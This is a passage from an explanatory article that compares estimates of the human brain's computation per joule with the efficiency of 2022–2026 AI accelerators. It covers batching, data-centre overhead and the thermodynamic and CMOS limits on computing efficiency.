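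That simple division probably gives too low a number, because the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the image networks of 2020 failed on altered pictures that people found easy. Still, if the brain needed vastly more than 10^17 FLOP/s, it would be a little surprising that a network could do even part of the visual cortex's job with so little computation. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

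### Counting messages instead of operations

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The test gives a computer a huge random network of points and links and measures how quickly it follows the links. If neurons are the points and synapses are the links, every impulse that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge.

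With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 impulses a second, the brain would score 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the top computer in the November 2014 ranking, scored 0.23 × 10^14, near the bottom of that range. AI Impacts converted TEPS to FLOP/s using data from eight supercomputers, which typically reached about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain's score corresponds to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

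Measuring communication is reasonable, since moving data limits many large computers and takes much of the brain's energy. But AI Impacts and Carlsmith both multiply the number of synapses by firing rate, so their estimates aren't very independent, although AI Impacts presents its measure as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. Converting AI Impacts' measure to FLOP then counts each impulse as about 500 FLOP, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. The 500 figure comes from the balance between arithmetic and communication in a few supercomputers, and there's no particular reason for the brain to have the same balance. The test networks also have an average of 32 links per point, while neurons have thousands.

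Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted also argued that because a neuron receives and sends a limited amount of information, the computation in between is probably simple. He thinks this may well be a good argument but couldn't derive a number from it. But small inputs can require enormous computations. Finding the prime factors of one number about 800 bits long, for example, took roughly 900 years of processor time.

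### What "enough" means

Carlsmith combined the methods and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his subjective estimates, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

Neither number is a count of the brain's operations. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the minimum is no higher, and it could be far lower if better algorithms exist. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and occupy most of the brain. If he is right, estimates based on the brain would be closer to the minimum, but Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim.

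In the mechanistic calculation, only the number of impulses arriving at synapses, 10^13 to 10^15 a second, describes physical events in the brain. The last factor, 1 to 100 FLOP per impulse, is the computation needed to imitate each event on a digital computer.

### Dividing by 20 watts

At 20 watts, Carlsmith's mechanistic range is equivalent to 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. His best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s is equivalent to 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A computer would have to be this efficient to do the brain's work on the brain's power, if its software needed as many operations as Carlsmith estimates. With software that needed fewer operations, a less efficient computer would be enough.

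Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 3.5 to 35 TOPS/W, or 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, is a much narrower range within Carlsmith's. Both use 20 watts and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Olin-Ammentorp fixes the firing rate at 0.7 impulses a second, which makes his low end seven times Carlsmith's. He also counts exactly one operation per impulse, which makes his high end about 140 times lower than Carlsmith's. His range therefore reflects only the uncertainty in the number of synapses. The count of one operation is itself debatable, because he compares an arriving impulse to a multiplication, while artificial networks multiply and then add, and counting both would double his result.

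*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 FLOP/s as its central value, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Its author, Sachin Sharma, says that counting only the impulses that cross synapses gives the low end, and including dendrites and slower chemical signals raises the figure. But impulses alone reach 10^15 a second only with the highest synapse count and the highest firing rate that Carlsmith considers plausible. Sharma also says his central value allows for the large share of neural energy used for communication. It's hard to see why that should change the count, since an impulse crosses a synapse however the brain divides its energy use.

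| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule at 20 W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 | 5 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^13 |
| Retina, from deep neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^18 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 |
| Olin-Ammentorp | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 |
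| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^15 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |

### Where the exaflop claim comes from

The best-known figure, an exaflop on 20 watts, is higher than most of these. In *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, published on the science site IFLScience in March 2026, Spalding told readers that they already own a computer "far more powerful than any AI out there". As evidence, she quoted Madhavan's sentence from his NIST article without his later caveats.

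In those caveats, Madhavan cited an appendix in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on brain emulation as his source. The appendix lists other people's estimates and contains no measurement of the brain. AI Impacts, which reproduces the list, remarks that some of the estimates don't look credible even at first glance.

Several estimates near 10^18 come from brain simulation. In 2009, researchers simulating cortex on a supercomputer estimated that simulating a whole human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who led another simulation project, gave about 10^18 for a very detailed model. Sandberg and Bostrom put a network of simple spiking neurons at 10^18, although Carlsmith noticed that the method they used elsewhere in the same chart would give ten times more. These are all estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain on a digital computer. Madhavan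 treats them as operations the brain itself performs, then compares them with Frontier's speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than synapses seem to need.

An older version of the claim appears in National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb*, which credits the engineer Kwabena Boahen with an estimate of 10^16 synaptic events a second on 10 watts. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had already reached 10^16 in 1989 by multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second. A year later the chip designer Carver Mead also gave 10^16, but he started from 10^16 synapses and 10 impulses a second, which multiply to 10^17. Lennie's energy budget suggests that 10 impulses a second is at least ten times too high, and the brain uses about twice as much power as the 10 watts Boahen assumed. Correcting both would lower his estimate from 10^15 events per joule to 5 × 10^13 or less.

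### A 2025 estimate of six exaflops

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) estimates the brain's maximum computing power at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. The per-second figure is about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Even at his highest count of 10^15 arriving impulses a second, each impulse would have to account for about 6,000 FLOP.

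Ma and Guo first simulated small groups of neurons, often five or ten, in a spherical arrangement that they found keeps energy use low. Some groups settled into long repeating patterns of activity, and different starting conditions often led to different patterns. Ma and Guo propose that the brain stores information in these patterns, with many small spheres combined into larger ones. They then converted the model's activity into FLOP/s in two ways, one based on the output of single impulses and the other on how much memory the brain can operate on in a given time. These gave maximums of 1.72 × 10^18 and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

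Ma and Guo's result therefore depends on whether real brains store information as their model does, which simulations of a few neurons can't establish. Their upper estimate of the brain's storage, 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, is over 10,000 times Olin-Ammentorp's highest estimate, which multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits. Ma and Guo also acknowledge that their architecture isn't well suited to floating-point arithmetic and that the brain needs a different measure of computing power.

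To check the estimate, they calculate that 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s would require at least 2.37 watts, given the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Since the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, they conclude that it is 79% efficient and that their estimate is reasonable. But this check can only rule out estimates that are too high, and Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would pass it even more easily.

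The 2.37 watts also works out to about 128 erased bits per FLOP. A digital chip might erase that many, the size of two 64-bit numbers, but the brain doesn't store 64-bit numbers. An efficiency of 79% would also be extraordinary for living tissue. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for the information they handle. If that is even roughly right, Ma and Guo's 79% more likely reflects a mistake in their conversion to FLOP than the brain's actual efficiency.

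## How many operations per joule do AI chips deliver?

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that went on sale in 2022, is a convenient chip to work through. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI hardware, lists its top speed as 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a common format for AI. Nvidia assumes 700 watts for each accelerator of this generation. Dividing speed by power gives

9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

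or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The same figure appears in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). It is about 19 times what KAIROS, the leader of the November 2025 Green500 list, achieved, largely because that list's test uses 64-bit numbers.

The H100's figure is a peak, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. It also doesn't measure speed. According to Epoch AI, Meta's MTIA chip reached 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, 50% more than the H100, but had less than a fifth of the H100's speed.

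### The accelerators of 2026

The table below gives peak efficiency for newer chips, calculated from the speeds their makers report. The power ratings for the Google and Amazon chips are estimates from a comparison in heise online's *Microsoft Azure*. Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, has two rows because Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts in its projections, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a final rating of 2,300 watts.

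| Chip | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Nvidia Rubin, higher rating | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | 1.7 | 6.8 | 14 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.6 | none listed |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 W | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

*Peak efficiency in trillions of FLOP per joule*

The 750-watt figure for Maia comes from Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The comparison on heise online lists 880 watts, which would lower Maia's operations per joule by 15%.

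Two other new chips are harder to compare. AMD lists a 4-bit peak of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s for its MI455X, slightly above Rubin's, but doesn't list its power draw. The MI455X would be more efficient than Rubin running at 1,800 watts only if it drew less than about 2,100 watts. Google says its eighth-generation TPUs have twice the performance per watt of the TPU v7, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. The new TPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers, so some of that gain may come from the shorter format.

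Epoch AI found in 2024 that the efficiency of leading chips had been growing by about 40% a year, doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives that rate in 2026. But the efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic has recently grown much more slowly. Rubin is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 after four years, while growth of 40% a year would have made it 3.8 times as efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* points out that Rubin isn't clearly more efficient than even its predecessor, Blackwell, because power per chip rose from about 1,000 watts to at least 1,800.

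AMD's chips show the same pattern. 16-bit speed nearly doubled between the MI300X of 2023 and the MI355X of 2025, but efficiency hardly changed because power also nearly doubled, from 750 to 1,400 watts according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*.

Most of the recent gain has come from using numbers with fewer bits. Rubin performs about 14 times as many operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic as the H100 does in 16-bit. Better 16-bit efficiency accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit accounts for a factor of almost 9.

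### Why shorter numbers raise the count

A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication, where each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. Halving the length of both numbers therefore cuts the work to roughly a quarter. It also halves the data that the chip stores and moves. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the overall efficiency gain at two to four times for each halving.

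Rubin's peak rate rises about a thousandfold as the numbers get shorter, from 33 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers to 4,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Length accounts for only part of this increase, because designers also decide how much of the chip to give each format. For example, Rubin can perform 17,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 250 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers.

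A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. An operation on 4-bit numbers is therefore less precise, and it can replace a 16-bit operation only if the model tolerates the extra rounding. Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, but developers may have to keep longer numbers for the sensitive parts of a calculation.

One way to allow for differences in precision is to count bit-operations, a unit Epoch AI uses to track how much computing a dollar buys. A simple version multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits. Rubin delivers the same number of bit-operations per joule in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and its advantage over the H100 shrinks from 14 times to 3.4 times. Over four years, that is a gain of about 36% a year, close to Epoch AI's trend.

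Makers can also raise the count by including operations the chip skips. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can save work by leaving out values at or near zero, a technique called sparsity. Rubin's 4-bit rating rises from 35,000 to 50,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity because the higher figure includes the skipped multiplications. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed benchmark scores that were largely maintained with sparsity, along with a pair of nearly identical images that the reporter called one handpicked data point.

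Sparsity inflates some comparisons between chip generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit inference, but that figure compares sparse arithmetic on Rubin with ordinary (dense) arithmetic on Blackwell. With dense arithmetic on both, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast. It also draws at least 1.8 times the power, so it performs at most about twice as many operations per joule.

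Dense figures are better for comparison with the brain, because the usual brain estimates count only impulses that arrive and leave out the far more numerous moments when a synapse receives nothing. Olin-Ammentorp notes that 4-bit weights are about as precise as synapses, whose strengths hold an estimated 4.7 bits. That makes 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic a closer match than 16-bit.

### The energy of moving data

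The peak figures all assume that numbers reach the arithmetic units as fast as the units can use them, which is often not the case for language models. The H100 has 50 megabytes of fast cache memory on the chip and 80 gigabytes of slower memory in packages beside it. A model with 10 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 10 gigabytes, 200 times the size of the cache, so nearly all of it sits in the slower memory. The chip has to read it from there, at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, each time it produces a token.

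If all 700 watts went into that stream, each byte would take 700 ÷ (3.3 × 10^12) joules, or about 210 picojoules. The actual figure is lower, because some of the power runs the rest of the chip. But a chip still draws power while it waits for data, so all 700 watts count toward the electricity bill.

| | H100 | Rubin at 1,800 W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 16-bit FLOP at peak speed | 0.7 pJ | 0.45 pJ |
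| One 4-bit FLOP at peak speed | not supported | 0.05 pJ |
| Reading one byte at full bandwidth, at most | 210 pJ | 94 pJ |

The H100 can perform 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Producing a token for one user requires only two operations for each one-byte (8-bit) parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units would be busy less than 1% of the time.

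The imbalance between computing speed and memory speed has since grown. At the 19.2 terabytes a second listed on Nvidia's product page, Rubin could do about 1,800 4-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte from memory. Between the two chips, bytes read per joule rose by a factor of 2.3, while peak operations per joule rose by a factor of 14, including the gain from the change of number format. Shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data to read, since a 4-bit parameter takes up only half a byte.

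Keeping the whole model on the chip would avoid most of this traffic, but cache memory needs six transistors for each bit, and Olin-Ammentorp points out that recent manufacturing processes have hardly shrunk these memory cells. Chip designers also try to reduce the number of memory reads. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, the MI455X can send the result of one read to many of its processing units at once, which saves power when several units need the same parameters.

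### Sharing one reading among many users

Batching applies the same idea to users. The H100's specifications are enough to fill in Olin-Ammentorp's formula for the energy per token, (mb + k)/b, for the 10-gigabyte model:

1. Reading 10 gigabytes at 3.3 terabytes a second takes 3 milliseconds. At 700 watts, that is 2.1 joules. This is k, which the whole batch shares.
2. The arithmetic for one token takes two operations for each of 10 billion parameters, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP. At 0.7 picojoules each, that is 0.014 joules. This is m, which every request adds.
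3. A batch of b requests takes 0.014b + 2.1 joules and produces b tokens, so each token takes 0.014 + 2.1/b joules.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Milliseconds between tokens | FLOP per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 9 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 3.2 | 9 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 5.1 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 23 | 1.2 × 10^12 |

A chip serving one user reaches about 1/150 of its peak efficiency. Serving 100 users at once cuts the energy per token by a factor of 60 and adds only two milliseconds of waiting. At 150 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic takes as much energy as reading the model's weights from memory, and sharing that reading among more requests saves little more energy. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 roughly halves the energy per token but makes every user wait more than four times as long.

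In real systems, k is probably lower than in this example, since a chip that is mostly waiting for memory may draw less than 700 watts. But m is higher, because the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation, which isn't shared between users and grows with the conversation's length. ServeTheHome reports that AI agents, which work through long series of steps, are increasing input lengths from 1,000–32,000 tokens to 100,000–400,000. A thousand conversations of that length wouldn't fit in the H100's memory alongside the model.

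Olin-Ammentorp found the same general pattern in benchmark results for 12 language models. As batch size increased, energy per token fell steeply at first and then levelled off, while the delay between tokens kept growing.

### From the chip to the data centre

An accelerator also needs a server, a network and a building. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 how much each adds at full load, mainly from the specifications of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The rest of the server multiplies the accelerators' power by 1.53, equipment outside the servers multiplies the result by 1.14, and cooling and other overhead multiply it by 1.4:

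1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

The accelerators' share of the power is therefore 1/2.44, or about 40%. The full division, rounded, looks like this:

| Use of power | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerators (GPUs) | 41% |
| Other processors, connections and storage in the servers | 22% |
| Network switches and management machines | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion | 29% |

The share of energy used by the accelerators varies between operators. In Google's measurement of Gemini prompts, active accelerators used 0.14 of the 0.24 watt-hours, or 58%, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 40%. Part of the difference is cooling and power conversion, which added only 9% at Google. Epoch AI's figure describes a data centre at maximum load, while Google measured its own buildings in ordinary use.

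Epoch AI's multiplier reduces the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule to about 5.8 × 10^11 for the whole facility. That figure still assumes the chip does arithmetic at full speed. AMD conceded to reporters that real performance is likely to be much lower than the peak, according to Tom's Hardware's comparison of the MI455X with Rubin. If a program kept the arithmetic units 40% busy, for example, the facility would deliver around 2 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

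*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes that AI hardware in 2026 delivers 10^12 FLOP per joule after losses to data movement, networking, cooling and idle time. That is too high for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic but reasonable for newer hardware, since Rubin would deliver as much in 8-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its peak speed, assuming Epoch AI's figures for data-center overhead.

Nvidia's figures are far more favourable. Its product page describes a 100-megawatt "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin chips and a dense 4-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule for the whole site. That is 2,500 watts of site power per chip, including cooling. At Epoch AI's ratio of site power to chip power, an 1,800-watt chip would need about 4,400 watts, and 100 megawatts would support about 23,000 chips.

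Real progress could explain some of the gap. Nvidia cools Rubin with water at 45°C, which can often release its heat outdoors without a chiller. Nvidia also smooths out peaks in power demand, and expects this and other measures to let the same power supply support up to 40% more chips. But if Rubin's servers had the same overhead as Blackwell's, they alone would need more than 2,500 watts per chip. It's hard to see how all 40,000 chips could run at full power at once, so the site may not be able to reach its peak speed on 100 megawatts.

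### The comparison with the brain

The estimates of the brain's computation in the previous section gave between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, with Carlsmith's best guess at 5 × 10^13. The answer to whether chips or brains do more per joule depends mostly on which of these is right:

| AI hardware | FLOP per joule | Brain, low end | Brain, best guess | Brain, high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
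| H100, 16-bit peak | 1.4 × 10^12 | chip ahead 3× | brain ahead 35× | brain ahead 3,500× |
| Rubin, dense 4-bit peak | 1.9 × 10^13 | chip ahead 39× | brain ahead 2.6× | brain ahead 260× |
| Delivered in practice, 2026 | 10^12 | chip ahead 2× | brain ahead 50× | brain ahead 5,000× |
| H100 with one user | 9 × 10^9 | brain ahead 50× | brain ahead 5,000× | brain ahead 500,000× |

The third row, from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, is the most realistic for a busy data centre. In that row, the brain ranges from about as efficient as AI hardware to several thousand times more efficient. Sharma gives the brain a lead of 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude, but he starts from 10^15 operations a second, which leaves out the lower estimates.

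The third row includes the buildings that house AI hardware, so the body's 100 watts would be a fairer comparison. With that figure, the brain would still be ten times as efficient under the best-guess estimate.

The chips' advantage over the low estimate for the brain is smaller than it looks, because that estimate counts one operation per impulse, while a chip's rating counts a multiplication and the addition after it as two. If each pair were counted as one operation, the number of operations per joule that chips deliver would fall to the brain's low estimate.

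Olin-Ammentorp estimated that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 accelerators he surveyed fell below that range, though some that used 4-bit or 8-bit integers approached or passed its lower limit. He expected the gap to narrow and perhaps disappear over the next decade. Based on peak figures, Rubin and Maia 200 are already within his range in 4-bit arithmetic.

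Madhavan's estimate that the brain is a million times more energy-efficient depends partly on his choice of the Frontier supercomputer for comparison. If we replace Frontier's 64-bit figure with the H100's 16-bit peak and keep his estimate for the brain, the brain's advantage falls to about 36,000-fold.

If delivered efficiency also grew by 40% a year, chips would close a 50-fold gap in about 12 years and a 5,000-fold gap in about 25, provided that physical limits allow that much improvement.

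### Memory and speed for a single user

The brain's advantage is much clearer in memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes. An MI455X has 0.432 terabytes, and a full rack of 72 has 31. Rubin has 288 gigabytes at 1,800 watts, or 0.16 gigabytes per watt. On that estimate, the brain holds 3,000 to 30,000 gigabytes per watt, roughly 20,000 to 200,000 times as much as Rubin.

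This compares capacity, and a model may need less of it than the brain has. The 10-gigabyte model in the batching example is thousands of times smaller than the brain by this measure, and models of that size can hold a conversation. Nobody knows how much of the information in synapses the brain uses. However, the estimate leaves out every property of a synapse except its strength, such as how reliably it releases its transmitter.

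A synapse also stores its strength where the brain uses it, so the brain has no equivalent of the 2.1 joules that the H100 uses to fetch parameters. Even if a network with 59 to 590 terabytes of parameters fitted in Rubin's memory, the chip would need 3 to 31 seconds to read it once, whereas a person can recognise about ten images a second. Software could skip the parts of the network that a given step doesn't need, as many large language models already do, but it would have to skip most of the network to match a person's speed.

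For a chatbot with millions of users, batching makes up for much of this weakness. A robot that has to react to its surroundings can't wait for a hundred other requests to form a batch, so its chip runs under the conditions in the table's last row, where the brain is more efficient on every estimate.

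## How close are brains and chips to the physical limits?

Brains and chips both use millions of times more energy per operation than the Landauer bound, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the bound in 1961. It applies to any machine that erases information, whether it is made of transistors or neurons. No useful machine could run right at the bound, so engineers also want to know how close a practical one could get.

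### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the result doesn't show which it was. Ordinary arithmetic loses information in the same way. Adding 58 and 23 gives 81, but nobody can tell from 81 alone which two numbers were added.

At the level of atoms, the laws of physics never let two different states merge into one. If the memory loses a distinction, the surroundings have to take it up, in the positions and motions of nearby atoms. That doubles the number of arrangements the surroundings might be in. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so doubling them adds k ln 2. Adding this much entropy to surroundings at absolute temperature T takes at least T times as much heat:

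heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at a room temperature of 300 kelvin and 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The limit is lower for a colder computer, but pumping out the heat with a refrigerator takes at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

Carlsmith mentions some controversy about the principle but says that experts widely accept it, and he cites laboratory tests. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored one bit in the position of a microscopic bead, which could sit in either of two neighbouring traps. To erase the bit, they manipulated the traps so that the bead always ended up in the same trap, wherever it had started. The slower they did this, the closer the average heat released came to kT ln 2. Yonggun Jun and colleagues confirmed the value more precisely in 2014.

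### How much computation 20 watts allows

Carlsmith's limit method starts from the most bits a brain could erase on its power supply:

20 W ÷ (3 × 10^-21 J per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

He uses body temperature because the brain loses heat to the blood and skull, so cold air outside the head makes no difference. Counting all 20 watts overstates the energy used for signalling, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to other tasks, but excluding that share would reduce the result by less than half.

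Converting this to FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. An operation that takes two n-bit numbers and returns one must discard at least n bits, unless the machine saves an input. The intermediate steps discard more. Carlsmith cites a comparison of digital multiplier circuits in which the most efficient design erased 8n² bits.

| Bits erased per operation | Most 4-bit operations per second | Most 8-bit operations per second |
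| --- | --- | --- |
| n, for the discarded input | 2 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 8n², for an efficient multiplier | 5 × 10^19 | 10^19 |

If the brain worked like a digital chip, the limits in the table would rule out 10^28 FLOP/s, the top of AI Impacts' range. The estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which comes from running a seven-layer network for every neuron, would be just under the highest limit in the table and above all the others.

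Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, because the brain may not do anything like a FLOP. He illustrates this by extending his comparison of brick and steel bridges. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of an old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. But if it is steel, the limit on mortar doesn't limit how many bricks an equivalent bridge would need. In the same way, if the brain does nothing like a FLOP, a limit on the bits it erases doesn't limit the FLOP/s needed to replace it.

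Even some hard computations need no erasure in principle. The product of two prime numbers has only one pair of prime factors, so finding the factors loses no information. A computer may still need an enormous number of operations to find them.

Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless expected the brain to erase far more bits than the number of FLOPs needed to match it. One argument is that useful thinking discards information. For example, to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right, the brain has to reduce the information from trillions of photons to a single choice.

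Other arguments point to the inefficiency of biological hardware. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that the nerves that carry a signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the bound requires for such a simple message. David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, made a similar point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, so he expects the limit method to substantially overestimate the brain's computation. Both acknowledge that some biological processes are very efficient, and Wolpert gives the example of making proteins.

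Carlsmith finds the hardware arguments stronger, though he notes that they barely depend on Landauer's principle. Michael Frank, a specialist in low-energy computing, thought some of the brain's computation might be nearly reversible and so escape the bound. The method is best treated as giving a loose upper limit, about a million times Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Why real machines use millions of times more

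Dividing the energy a machine uses per operation by kT ln 2 shows how far it is from the bound. In the table below, one operation in the brain is one impulse arriving at a synapse, and its energy is the brain's total power of 20 watts divided by the number of these impulses per second.

| Operation | Joules | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, 10^15 impulses a second | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million |
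| Brain, 10^13 impulses a second | 2 × 10^-12 | 700 million |
| H100, one 16-bit FLOP at peak | 7 × 10^-13 | 250 million |
| Rubin at 1,800 W, one 4-bit FLOP at peak | 5 × 10^-14 | 18 million |

By this crude measure, chips fall within the brain's range. The multiples overstate the waste, because each of these operations involves more than one bit and because some of the energy is hard to avoid in a reliable machine.

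An energy barrier keeps a switch in its state, but random thermal motion sometimes carries the switch over the barrier, with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. At a height of kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the switch is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, a barrier of 40 kT would produce about 60 errors a second, while a barrier of 60 kT would produce about one every three months. That reliability requires a barrier nearly 90 times the Landauer bound of kT ln 2, and an ordinary chip turns all of that energy into heat when the switch changes state.

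Sending data through wires takes more energy than switching logic gates. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that switching one gate takes between 0.1 and 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5,000. A whole 16-bit FLOP on the H100 takes about 700 femtojoules.

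Wires use a lot of energy because each one stores charge. The chip charges a wire to send a 1 and drains it to send a 0, losing the energy as heat. Smaller transistors store less charge, but a millimetre of wire stores about as much as it did in 2007, and a modern chip has kilometres of wire.

Transistors also leak a little current when idle. At a leakage of 10 billionths of an amp each, 80 billion transistors at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts. Manufacturers have adopted transistors with a raised fin, which leak far less. This is largely why leakage did not become the main drain on power, as industry forecasters in the early 2000s had expected it would. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion fin transistors might waste only about 0.01 watts.

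### How much further ordinary chips can go

Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, used these three losses to estimate the best efficiency that CMOS, today's standard transistor technology, can ever reach. They considered 4-bit arithmetic and found that leakage was small enough to ignore. That left

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

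where capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt.

For the first term, they assumed 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound. They counted about 300 transistors in a simple 4-bit multiplier, of which perhaps 30 would switch in each operation. Real chips also need control circuits, so they allowed for up to 3,000 switches per operation. If only switching used energy, the limit would be between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

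The wire term is even less certain:

| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance per metre, in farads | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Average length of a wire, in nanometres | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Multiplying these together gives limits of about 2 × 10^13 to 10^19 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues list a top value of 1.3 × 10^18, which seems to be an error, since they use 10^19 elsewhere in the paper. Voltage has a large effect because it is squared in the calculation. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complicated circuits would work at that voltage, so they use 0.1 volts as the minimum.

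They then drew many random values from these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy rises with the square of a number's length, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit arithmetic is then 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's peak. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

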